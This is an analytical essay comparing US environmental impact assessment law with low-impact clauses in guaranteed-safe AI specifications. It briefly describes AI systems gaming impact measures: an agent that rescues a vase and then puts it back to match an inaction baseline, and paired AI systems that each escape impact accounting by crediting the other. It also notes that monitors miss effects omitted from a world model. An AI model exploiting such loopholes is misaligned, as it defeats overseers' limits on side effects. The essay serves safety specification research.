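# Environmental impact assessment as a precedent for general low-impact clauses in AI safety specifications

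## What a low-impact clause is, and how environmental assessment resembles one

A low-impact clause, or catch-all constraint, is a general requirement that an action's effects stay small, including effects that nobody has listed. AI safety researchers have proposed such clauses for systems whose designers cannot list every possible harm in advance. Environmental law has had a similar requirement since the US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. The resulting procedure, environmental impact assessment, spread to many countries and has left half a century of records, including predictions that people could later check, thresholds that regulators had to defend, and court cases over effects that an assessment missed. The AI clauses have no comparable record, because researchers have only tried them as penalties, mostly in small simulated worlds. Environmental assessment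 is therefore a sensible place to study how general clauses fail and when they work.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the variables outside the model

The clause matters most in proposals to prove that AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a family of designs meant to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They object that current testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release.

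The design has three parts. The *world model* is a formal description of the world used to check the system's actions. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers often cannot justify any single probability. The *safety specification* assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the system uses to pick actions. The *verifier* computes or bounds that score, ideally with a proof that a small separate program can check. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

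A toy case shows how much such a proof covers. Suppose an AI controls a pump that cools a machine with river water. The world model has one state variable, the machine's temperature. Each minute the machine warms by 6 degrees, and each unit of water pumped cools it by 2 degrees. The pump can deliver 0 to 5 units a minute. The specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 80 degrees. The machine starts at 70 degrees, and the policy pumps at least 3 units a minute whenever the temperature is above 74.

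The proof has two cases. If the temperature is 74 degrees or below, one minute adds at most 6 degrees, so it stays at or below 80. If it is above 74, three units of water cancel the warming, so the temperature does not rise. The verifier can certify the policy with probability 1.

The warm water goes back into the river, which has little effect in a wide river but kills the fish in a shallow one. The proof is identical in both cases because the river's temperature is not in the policy, the model or the specification. The warming is an *omitted effect*, meaning a real effect of an action on something the model leaves out.

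To address completeness, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", with conservative overestimates where feasible. But relevance depends on what the specification mentions, so the river is irrelevant to a specification that mentions only machine temperature. They also recommend monitoring the system in operation and handing control to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. In the toy case, the monitor would trigger this handover if the river became so warm that it cooled the machine less well. If the damage affects only the river, every temperature reading matches the prediction and the monitor doesn't detect the damage.

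Andrew Dickson has objected that the approach's guarantees apply to simplified representations and not to the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes the point and answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model correctly puts a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value, a proof built on that model also holds in reality. This is a good answer for variables that the model contains, but it helps less with the river. A model that omits the river is compatible with any river temperature, so nobody can derive a limit on river temperature from it. The verifier makes no mistake in this case, because checking the river was not part of its task. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about world models written as verified programs, where the remaining error is in the specification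 and in perception.

### The clause and its three choices

Existing specifications contain part of what a low-impact clause needs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple (2024) gave a sample specification. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI's control harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, Ammann moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools and made cybersecurity the first application, but kept the comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification.

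The sample has a point of comparison and a numerical limit, but it covers one listed kind of effect, harm to a person. A low-impact clause extends the comparison to everything else. A commenter on davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that Dalrymple posted under his online name, put such a clause in a parenthesis. The statement to prove was that a policy puts two near-identical strawberries on a plate "(and has no other high-level effect)". In general form:

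**do the task, subject to d(outcome, baseline) ≤ ε**

Here the outcome is the state of the world after the system has acted, the *baseline* is the state with which the outcome is compared, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the limit. The verifier would have to show that the inequality holds, at least with high probability, under every distribution the world model allows.

Most research penalises impact instead of limiting it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) gave the AI the goal U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight given to impact. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh any amount of impact, so they also put an upper bound on u. A hard limit prevents this trade-off. It also suits verification better, since Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely,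 leaving it no reason to keep optimising.

Two arguments support using low impact as a proxy for safety. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) repeats one from earlier work, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. The other, from Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact*, is the hope that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler concept than any full list of bad effects, and so easier to define or to train. Neither argument is a proof, and designers still have to choose three things that the formula leaves open.

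To measure an AI's impact, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the outcome with a baseline world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Later work uses two other baselines, in which the AI does nothing from the start or does nothing from the latest step onward, and the choice between them changes the AI's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues discuss an AI that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the rescued vase counts as a deviation, so the AI collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The second, stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes the reason to close a door the AI opened on its way out. Inaction can be dangerous too, since the toy machine passes 80 degrees in the second minute with the pump off.

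Every action physically changes everything a little, so the distance measure d has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of coarse, unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measuring how much the AI's presence changes the probability of any combination of their values. They reason that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Other measures count the states that the AI puts out of reach, or track changes in its ability to pursue other goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) points out that existing measures need observable states, which open-ended environments do not provide. Any measure also involves value judgments, because somebody has to decide that a hurricane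 counts for more than an ordinary change in the weather.

Let d be the amount of water pumped, against a baseline of none, and let ε be the limit the clause places on d. Over 100 minutes the toy machine warms by 600 degrees and can keep only 10 of them, so the pump must deliver at least 295 units. If ε is 290, no policy can do the task, and if ε is 500, the pump's maximum, the clause excludes nothing. Between 295 and 500, ε determines how much the river warms, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during operation and guarantees a rate of violations, but someone still has to choose that rate.

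In the same example, the clause also limits an effect that the model omits. The river is still missing from the model, but a limit of 300 units of water keeps the warming to at most 300 times whatever one unit causes. The designers do not know that figure, but the warming is bounded because it happens to move with a variable that the model does contain. The clause offers no protection against omitted effects without such a link. Reading "all other effects" literally does not help, because every effect in the world would then be relevant to the specification and the world model would have to be complete, which Dalrymple and colleagues say it need not be. Even partial models are hard to build, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct". In practice, somebody decides which effects the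 clause covers, as environmental assessors do for every project.

### The steps of an environmental assessment

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines environmental impact assessment as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating a proposal's effects before anyone makes a major decision or commitment. The details vary by country, but the steps are much the same everywhere. Suppose the owner of the cooling plant applies for a permit.

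*Screening*, the first step, decides whether a project needs a full assessment, often by rules based on its size or type. A size rule gives developers a reason for *project splitting*, dividing one activity into parts that each stay under the threshold, such as two small pumping stations instead of one large one.

In *scoping*, assessors decide which effects, places and periods the assessment will cover. IAIA's *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* describes the aim as finding the impacts that are "likely to be important". Assessors must judge this before studying the impacts. If they leave out a spawning ground ten kilometres downstream, the later steps will omit it too and can still look thorough.

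*Prediction* compares the expected state of the river with and without the plant, so it needs a baseline, as the clause does. The calculations often have their own cut-offs. Calculated effects below a *minimum value* are recorded as zero, and a model stops calculating effects beyond a *distance cut-off* from the source.

The next element is the *significance threshold*, the level above which a predicted effect counts in the decision. For the river, it might be half a degree of warming. The threshold corresponds to ε, and here too somebody has to defend the choice, which is often a verbal judgment rather than a number.

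*Mitigation* means changing the project to reduce its effects, for instance by adding a pond where the water cools before it returns to the river. IAIA puts this step before judging significance, so it judges only the effects that remain. The drawback is that a developer can bring a predicted effect under the threshold by promising a pond that nobody has yet built or tested.

*Cumulative effects* are the combined effects of a project and all other past, present and expected activities on the same resource. IAIA's *EIA 'best practice'* (2002), a training handout, includes them in what an assessment should address. Ten plants that each warm the river by 0.3 degrees would all pass a half-degree test, but together they would warm it by 3 degrees. One remedy is an *effect budget*, a fixed limit on total change to a resource, shared among everyone who affects it. This problem is arguably worse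 for AI clauses. Arbital describes two AI systems with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Compared with doing nothing, each has almost no impact, because the other would have done the work anyway, but the pair may have a very large impact.

*Follow-up* is measurement after approval that compares actual effects with predicted ones. According to the same handout, it should also look for unforeseen impacts, so it gives a second chance to catch effects that scoping left out, but only if someone measures them. A monitor that only tests the model's own predictions would not measure those effects.

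| Step in an environmental assessment | Counterpart in an AI specification |
|---|---|
| Screening | The rule for which actions need a proof and which go ahead without one |
| Scoping | The choice of variables, places and time span in the world model |
| Prediction | Running the world model under the AI's policy and under the baseline |
| Significance | The distance measure d and the limit ε |
| Mitigation | Revising the policy until it meets the clause |
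| Cumulative effects | One limit on the combined actions of all systems over time, in place of a limit per action |
| Follow-up | Monitoring in operation, including measurements of things outside the world model |

Environmental assessment differs most from a low-impact clause in how it affects the final decision. An assessment informs an official, who in many systems may approve a project despite large predicted effects, while a low-impact clause rules out every policy that exceeds its limit. Evidence about how well assessors predict effects therefore applies to AI more directly than evidence about what officials did with the predictions.

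Some governments and companies complete algorithmic impact assessments before they put an automated system into use. These assessments also borrow from environmental law, but they do not constrain the actions that the system then takes.

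## The US National Environmental Policy Act and the limits of its effects clause

In part of one sentence written in 1969, Congress required federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on the environmental impact of "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The Act lists no pollutants, species or distances. Almost any permit has consequences that continue indefinitely, so someone has to decide where an agency may stop counting them. Courts and a White House office made most of those decisions for half a century, until the Supreme Court left many of them to the agencies in 2025.

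Schiff and Yates (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, recount that Senator Henry Jackson's early draft of the Act required a finding that the agency had studied the impacts and that any unavoidable harm was justified. Senator Edmund Muskie distrusted agencies that pursued a single mission. The two compromised by replacing the finding with a "detailed statement" that included input from outside agencies. The Supreme Court has since read the Act as purely procedural, so an official who has properly described a project's harm may still approve it. In the terms of a guaranteed-safe AI design, the Act's requirements apply almost entirely to the world model rather than the policy.

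### Three tiers of review

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) describes three tiers of environmental review. A *categorical exclusion* covers a type of action that the agency judges to normally have no significant effect. Such actions usually need no study of their own. If no exclusion applies and the action does not clearly call for a full review, the agency writes a short *environmental assessment*. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact or prepares a full *environmental impact statement*, which must cover foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives and any irreversible use of resources.

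The word "normally" allows an exclusion to cover an individual project that does serious harm. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 permits for pumps like the one in the cooling example, and 999 of the pumps warm a river by 0.01 degrees while one warms a shallow river by 5 degrees and kills its fish. The average is about 0.015 degrees, so the agency is right that such permits normally have no significant effect. As a safeguard, the exclusion doesn't apply to a project with any of a list of *extraordinary circumstances*, but somebody has to notice that one is present, without the study that would have shown it. The Macondo oil well, which blew out in 2010, went ahead under an exclusion. An AI specification that lets routine-looking actions proceed without a proof would have the same weakness.

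### Adding up the effects of separate actions

The Act's 1969 wording did not settle whether an agency could assess its projects one at a time. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the Atomic Energy Commission's programme to develop the fast breeder, a new kind of nuclear reactor. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, in the Environmental Law Reporter, recounts that the court required the commission to assess the cumulative effects of the whole programme, in addition to preparing separate statements for each test facility and demonstration reactor. The commission's own brief had quoted testimony by its chairman that supported this broader assessment. The opinion in the Federal Reporter repeats his view that the public had a right to know the combined implications of many such plants, "rather than looking at each facility microscopically".

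Three years later, the Supreme Court limited this idea in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted a single impact statement on all coal development in the Northern Great Plains, a region of 90,000 square miles in four states with 30 active or proposed mines. The Court refused because no federal plan for the region existed, and without one nobody could predict how much mining there would be. It accepted that an agency must consider several coal proposals together if they are pending at the same time and have cumulative effects on a region, but not projects that officials merely contemplate. If those projects become proposals later, the Court reasoned, agencies will measure their effects in separate statements, against an environment that presumably already reflects the earlier projects.

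That reasoning lets the baseline move. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the effects of successive projects on one river, and let ε be the significance threshold. If each statement takes the river as it finds it, the nth project faces only the test

**eₙ ≤ ε**

and any number of projects can pass. A cumulative test is

**e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≤ ε**

At a half-degree threshold, the ten 0.3-degree plants from the earlier example all pass the first test, but the second plant fails the cumulative test because it brings the total to 0.6 degrees. A conscientious agency could also report the running total under the first approach, but *Kleppe* provided no figure to compare it with.

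In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that the Act created, issued regulations for all agencies. They defined cumulative impact as an action's "incremental impact" when "added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever undertakes them. The definition therefore covered private projects and projects finished long ago. It also seems to have covered some future projects that nobody had formally proposed, which *Kleppe* had left out. The council probably meant to turn what courts had required case by case into one rule. President Carter's 1977 order, which led to the regulations, had asked more modestly for shorter and more useful statements.

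The definition of cumulative impact specified which effects agencies had to add up, but neither it nor the Act limited the total. An agency that found a large cumulative impact had to write a full environmental impact statement and could then go ahead. An effect budget would need both the same sum and a limit on it.

### Where an effect stops counting

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was shut down for refuelling at the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later had to decide whether it could restart. The commission considered low-level radiation, fog from the cooling towers, warm water flowing into the Susquehanna River and the risk of another accident. A residents' group argued that it also had to assess the psychological harm a restart would cause people living nearby.

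The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the residents in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The justices accepted that human health includes psychological health, but they read the Act as covering only effects with "a reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. They compared this requirement to proximate cause, the doctrine in accident law that people are not liable for very remote consequences of their actions. The residents' fear came from the risk of an accident, and a risk is not itself a physical change, so the Act did not cover the fear. The damage an actual accident would cause was a separate question, which the commission had assessed.

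The Court also gave the example of stricter federal standards that force hospitals to close. Many people might suffer serious harm to their health, but the health department would not need an impact statement, because the harm would not result from a change in the physical environment. A low-impact clause that covers only physical variables would have the same gap, since an AI system could frighten or mislead many people while hardly changing variables such as air pressure.

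In 2004, *Public Citizen* added a test of whether an agency can control an effect. The United States had kept most Mexican trucks out of its interior since 1982, but in 2001 the President announced that he intended to let them in. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing applications from Mexican carriers until it had issued safety rules, so the trucks could not enter without those rules. In its environmental assessment, the agency nevertheless counted only the small effects of extra roadside inspections, such as added emissions and noise, and found no significant impact.

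The choice of baseline produced this result. The agency described three scenarios:

| Scenario | Effects |
|---|---|
| The President keeps the ban | none |
| The President lifts the ban and the agency issues no rules | trucks |
| The President lifts the ban and the agency issues the rules | trucks and inspections |

It measured the effect of its rules as the difference between the third scenario and the second. Both scenarios include the trucks, so the difference is only the inspections. Measured against the first scenario, the effect would have included both the trucks and the inspections. The second scenario was legally impossible because of the bar Congress had imposed.

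The Supreme Court approved the assessment unanimously. The agency had to register any carrier that met its safety and financial rules, so it had no power to keep the trucks out, and a study of their pollution could not have changed its decision. Under what the Court called a "rule of reason", agencies need to gather only information that would be useful to them. The challengers also lost on the cumulative-impact definition, which required the agency to consider its rules against a background that included the trucks but did not make the trucks an effect of the rules. In the Court's view, the actions of the President and Congress were the legal cause of the trucks' entry. The duty to write statements falls on federal agencies, so no assessment had to cover the trucks.

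This rule is sensible for a single decision-maker, since there is little point in forbidding an AI system to cause things it cannot prevent. It becomes a problem when several actors share control and each can attribute the effect to the others. The two AI systems in Arbital's example, each ready to finish the other's task, would both pass such a test.

### The Utah railway

Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway out of the Uinta Basin. The project aimed to quadruple the basin's oil production, according to KUNC's *Supreme Court backs Utah oil railroad expansion* (2025), and most of the oil would go to distant refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, finished an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages in August 2021 and authorised the line that December. The statement did not fully analyse the resulting increases in drilling upstream, in the basin,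 and in refining downstream, on the Gulf Coast of Louisiana and Texas.

The D.C. Circuit threw out the Board's approval of the railway in 2023. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the judges relied on *Public Citizen*. The Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits, so in the judges' view it had the power to prevent the drilling and the refining. Increasing oil production was also the undisputed purpose of the line, so these effects were foreseeable.

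On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not participating. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five. His opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, 2025) gives two grounds. First, courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of an environmental impact statement, and the D.C. Circuit had not given it. Second, the Act focuses on the project at hand, so the Board did not have to address projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. The drilling and refining were also outside the Board's regulatory authority, and private companies would decide whether to start them.

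Whether an effect counts does not depend on its physical distance from the project. As Kranz and Perls point out, the majority accepted that a statement may have to cover run-off that harms fish many miles away, or emissions that drift downwind. In the cooling example, the warm water would still count at a spawning ground ten kilometres downstream. Pollution from a second factory that opened because of the plant would probably not count, even if it were equally predictable, because it depends on somebody else's decision.

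Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. She wrote that it "follows inexorably from our precedent" (quoted in Fredrikson). She would first ask whether the agency's governing statute lets it change or reject a project because of the harm in question. The agency need not study the harm if the statute doesn't allow this, but if it does, a court would ask whether the agency acted reasonably in treating the effect as too remote. The railway case ended at the first step because, in her view, the Board could not reject a line over harm done by the products it would carry. The majority also noted that the railway, as a common carrier, could not turn away particular kinds of freight.

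The two opinions would probably lead to different results for an agency that does have the power to refuse a project. Suppose a statute let an agency reject a pipeline because of pollution from the gas field that feeds it. Under Sotomayor's test, the agency would have to study that pollution or justify calling it too remote. Under the majority's test, it could classify the gas field as a separate project. Kranz and Perls read the decision to mean that courts should defer to that classification, which would let the agency set the scope of its own review.

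Most of an AI system's influence passes through other people's choices, because people run the code it writes and act on its advice. If a low-impact clause excluded whatever third parties initiate, it would exclude most of the ways the system could do large-scale harm. If the developer also decided which consequences counted as separate, the clause would constrain very little.

None of these cut-offs depends on how bad the distant effect would be. In *Metropolitan Edison* a harm that was too remote from the physical environment stayed outside the Act regardless of its gravity. The appeals court in *Kleppe* had proposed something different for deciding when an agency must start work on a statement. It would have weighed four things:

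- how likely and how imminent the programme was
- how much information was available on its effects and the alternatives
- how far officials were already making commitments that they could not undo
- how severe the effects would be

The Supreme Court rejected this balancing test because the statute doesn't mention one. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, thought the test sensible and warned that if courts wait for a formal proposal, the remedy they can offer is often inadequate. The majority's objection rested on the wording of one American law, so it does not bind someone writing an AI specification. The rejected test is arguably the better model for such a specification, because a verifier that already works with probabilities can also weigh severity, and the harms that most worry AI safety researchers may be both remote and very large.

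### The repeal of the common rules

Apart from replacing a rule on worst-case analysis in 1986, the Council on Environmental Quality left its regulations almost unchanged for four decades. In 2020 the first Trump administration narrowed the definition of effects and dropped the cumulative-impact requirement, and in 2022 the Biden administration restored both. The second Trump administration removed the regulations. In January 2025 Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order, and the council concluded that without it, it might have no power to bind other agencies. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final on January 8. The council had received about 108,000 comments, including some 90,000 form letters and 457 unique comments, but none changed its conclusion about its authority.

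The 1978 definition of cumulative impact disappeared with the rest of the council's regulations. The Act remains in force, and since a 2023 amendment it has required agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But it does not contain the term "cumulative effects", as the council reminded agencies in February 2025. Kranz and Perls doubt that courts will keep requiring cumulative impact analysis without a regulation, because *Seven County* focuses so heavily on the single proposed project.

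Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, deleted references to the council's regulations from its rules in July 2025. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It moved most of the department's procedures into a handbook, which officials can change more quickly than a regulation.

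The department kept its categorical exclusions in the regulation and made them more flexible. Its bureaus may now combine several exclusions to cover one action made up of smaller ones. Each exclusion rests on a judgment that actions in its category normally have no significant effect, which may not hold for a combination. Bureaus must still check for extraordinary circumstances, but the department removed some items from the list, including highly controversial environmental effects and possible violations of environmental law. The list still includes actions with highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, or with unknown risks. That item is the closest the rule comes to a provision for omitted effects.

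The council has also loosened the evidence requirements for new exclusions. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, guidance issued in April 2026 lets agencies cite past assessments as evidence that a type of action is normally harmless. The 2010 guidance it replaced required agencies to check the predictions in those assessments by monitoring what happened afterwards. Losing that requirement is probably more serious than some of the better-known changes. An unchecked prediction that one project would do little harm can now help exempt a whole class of projects from individual study, which is safe only if audits show that such predictions usually hold.

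On June 29, 2026, the council withdrew 18 more guidance documents, the oldest from 1976. It described many of them as obsolete or out of line with current law or administration policy. Agencies have therefore lost most of their common instructions on what to count. Differences between agencies may do little harm when each assesses its own projects in isolation, but a cumulative total needs one rule for what to include. AI systems that share an effect budget would also need one. If one developer counted the consequences of its users' decisions and another did not, nobody could tell how much of the budget remained.

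### The dispute over delay

Supporters of the narrower reading argue that the old one had made building things too slow. The majority in *Seven County* described a "legislative acorn" that had grown into a "judicial oak" (quoted in Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction*, 2025). Fear of lawsuits led agencies to write ever longer statements and spend ever more time on them. The statement for the Utah line, for example, ran to thousands of pages and still failed in the appeals court, and construction had not begun three and a half years after the Board approved the line. Schiff and Yates trace the problem to 1971, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Calvert Cliffs* that courts should strictly enforce the Act's procedures.

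Other evidence of delay is more anecdotal. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* attributes a 17-year delay at a gold mine in Alaska to the Act and the lawsuits it allowed. Two of the lawyers who wrote the article had represented a mining association in *Seven County*. A single example from people with a stake in the argument is weak evidence about the typical project.

Even so, the argument's central point is sound. If an agency must show that it has considered every foreseeable effect, an opponent can always name one more, and the agency can never finish. Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA* notes that the concurring justices also rejected foreseeability alone as a sufficient reason to study a separate project.

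Critics answer that the Supreme Court never favored broad review. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts eighteen Supreme Court decisions under the Act, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. Schiff and Yates, on the other side, cite the same record as proof that lower courts had been ignoring the Supreme Court for decades. The record is consistent with both arguments, so it does not settle whether the lower courts' reading was a good one.

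Kranz and Perls have more practical objections. They argue that the older requirements improved many decisions. They also doubt that shorter reviews will save time, since agencies that cut public comment may face more lawsuits and other opposition. They see a risk of project splitting too, because the line between a separate project and an artificially divided one is now less clear. Meanwhile, the Interior Department has offered some energy projects a full impact statement in 28 days, compared with the usual limit of two years.

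The majority reasoned that the railway's statement could leave out drilling and refining because other agencies would assess those projects in their own reviews. Kranz and Perls's most important objection for AI is that the Court offered no evidence for this assumption and did not consider that more projects may become exempt from review. Engineers who verify software use a similar argument when they prove one component safe by assuming that another behaves correctly, which is sound only if someone also proves the assumption.

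## Two effects left out of assessments, the Macondo blowout and mercury below Muskrat Falls

The Minerals Management Service, then the part of the US Interior Department that leased the seabed for oil and gas, carried out four environmental reviews before BP drilled the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. None of them examined a spill as large as the one that followed, because officials considered a spill that size too unlikely. In Labrador, the company that dammed the Churchill River at Muskrat Falls predicted in its assessment that mercury from the reservoir would fade out soon after the river's mouth and so would not affect the large fjord beyond.

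### Four reviews before the Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded above the Macondo well, killing eleven people. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a report for the US Congress, gives the total leak as 4.9 million barrels. Crews captured about 800,000 of them, and the other 4.1 million went into the Gulf.

The agency had spread its reviews over the stages of offshore leasing. This practice, called *tiering*, lets an agency address general questions once in a broad study and refer back to it in later, narrower ones.

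| Stage | Spill considered |
|---|---|
| Five-year leasing programme, April 2007 | 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Eleven lease sales in the Gulf, April 2007 | 4,600 barrels, with a model of how the slick would disperse |
| Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo block, October 2007 | No new analysis |
| BP's exploration plan, spring 2009 | None, because officials applied a categorical exclusion |

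At its early rate of about 62,000 barrels a day, the well released 4,600 barrels in less than two hours.

The officials accepted that large spills could happen. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) notes that the lease-sale statement called spills above 1,000 barrels "low-probability events" but put the chance of at least one over 40 years at 69 to 86 percent. Both descriptions can be right, since a small chance per well adds up over hundreds of wells. Alexander found that the same statement gave a chance above 99 percent of a spill larger than 10,000 barrels. The two figures must cover different activities, because every spill above 10,000 barrels is also above 1,000. The higher one probably includes more of the Gulf's oil industry. The agency modelled the most likely size of a large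 spill but nothing bigger.

The last review, the one closest to the drilling, was the least thorough. It was done under a categorical exclusion, the lightest of the Act's three tiers. The exclusion covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf and dated from before deepwater drilling became widespread. It made exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and for new or unusual technology, but officials did not apply them to a well in 4,992 feet of water. They checked for shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but did not analyse blowouts, on the grounds that the lease-sale reviews had already done so. By law they had 30 days to decide on the plan. The agency approved BP's later drilling permits under a second exclusion, including the last permit on April 15, 2010, the day BP submitted it.

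According to the Council on Environmental Quality, BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* listed a much larger worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the rate the well later reached. A different office of the same agency compared this figure with BP's stated capacity to respond to a spill. The environmental documents never included the figure, so the assessment left out the effect even though the agency had an estimate of its size.

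Courts had let agencies defer the question from one stage to the next. In the 1980s, opponents of a lease sale in Alaska wanted the agency to study a spill of more than 100,000 barrels. The federal appeals court for the western states said in 1984 that better information would come later, when companies surveyed their tracts and planned production. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit refused to consider whether the statement for the Gulf's five-year programme was adequate, and suggested that challengers wait for the leasing stage. When BP submitted its plan, officials relied on the analysis from the leasing stage. Alexander says this may reverse the purpose of tiering, because the analysis stopped just as drilling became imminent. She adds that agencies should not use an exclusion on the grounds that they studied the effects earlier.

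### What an outsider could have known about blowouts

In 1979 an exploratory well called Ixtoc I blew out in the Mexican part of the Gulf and released about 3.5 million barrels of oil over nine months, close to the amount from Macondo. The Minerals Management Service discussed the damage in its lease-sale statement but left Ixtoc out of its calculation of spill probabilities because the well was outside US waters. The exclusion had some justification, since Mexican rigs worked under different rules and inspectors. But it removed the one event in the Gulf that showed how large a blowout there could become.

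The US record gave less reassurance than it seemed to. In May 2000 the agency had published an assessment of deepwater drilling, which counted 901 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water from 1971 to 1995 and no major blowout among them. Suppose the true chance of a major blowout was 1 in 300 per well. The probability of 901 wells without one would then be

**(299/300)⁹⁰¹ ≈ 0.05**

which is low, but not low enough to rule the rate out by the usual statistical standard. At the same rate, the chance of at least one major blowout among the next 500 wells would be

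**1 − (299/300)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81**

Nobody had shown that the risk was this high, but 901 good outcomes were too few to show that it was much lower. Anyone with the published figures could have done this calculation.

The same assessment estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days and recommended further research on the consequences. The accompanying decision document concluded that no drilling decisions needed to wait for the results. Several studies on these subjects appeared over the next eight years, but the Council on Environmental Quality found that none of the later reviews for the Macondo block incorporated them.

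By 2007, an outsider could have known that a well in the Gulf could leak millions of barrels, that a deepwater leak might continue for months, and that the agency had analysed only much smaller spills. An outsider could not have predicted that this particular well would fail.

### The White House review and the changes after it

The council published its review in August 2010. It avoided judging whether any of the agency's documents had been legally adequate, partly because of the lawsuits over the spill. It mainly criticised tiering for having become so hard to follow that neither officials nor the public could tell whether anybody had examined a given effect. Protective measures the agency relied on in the broad studies did not consistently reappear in the later ones. The council recommended analysing the consequences of catastrophic spills even when they are unlikely, reviewing individual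 deepwater projects using site-specific information, and reconsidering the old exclusions. It also supported asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit.

On the day of the report, the Interior Department stopped using the exclusion for wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed. Officials now decide whether a plan needs its own assessment by checking for extraordinary circumstances, including the item on uncertain effects and unknown risks, according to *Status of Gulf of Mexico Plans* from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, one of the agency's successors. That item was already available in 2009, but a director had not yet told staff to apply it to deepwater drilling.

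BOEM still assesses each plan separately after the repeal of the common federal rules. It reviewed a BP exploration plan on its own in July 2025 (*Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. R-7376*, 2025), and its *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment No. N-10256* reached a finding of no significant impact under the department's rules of February 2026. Tiering also continues, and the 2025 assessment lists earlier lease-sale statements among its related documents. A separate assessment for each plan is therefore an improvement only if somebody checks that the earlier statements cover the spill in question.

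### The duty to describe the worst case

From 1978 to 1986, the council's regulations required an agency with "incomplete or unavailable information" about an action's effects to include a worst-case analysis and say how likely the worst case was. Without this rule, an agency might have used the lack of data as a reason to leave the effect out.

The rule's obvious weakness was that people can always imagine something worse. In 1986 the council replaced it with a more limited duty. The agency first had to say what information was missing, then obtain it if it was essential and not exorbitantly expensive. Otherwise the agency had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. Catastrophic effects still counted "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided the analysis had scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture.

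The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute about a planned ski resort in Washington State. An appeals court had ruled that the government still had to prepare a worst-case analysis, but the justices held that the Act had never required one. In their view, the new rule kept the duty to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact" and based the description on scientific opinion.

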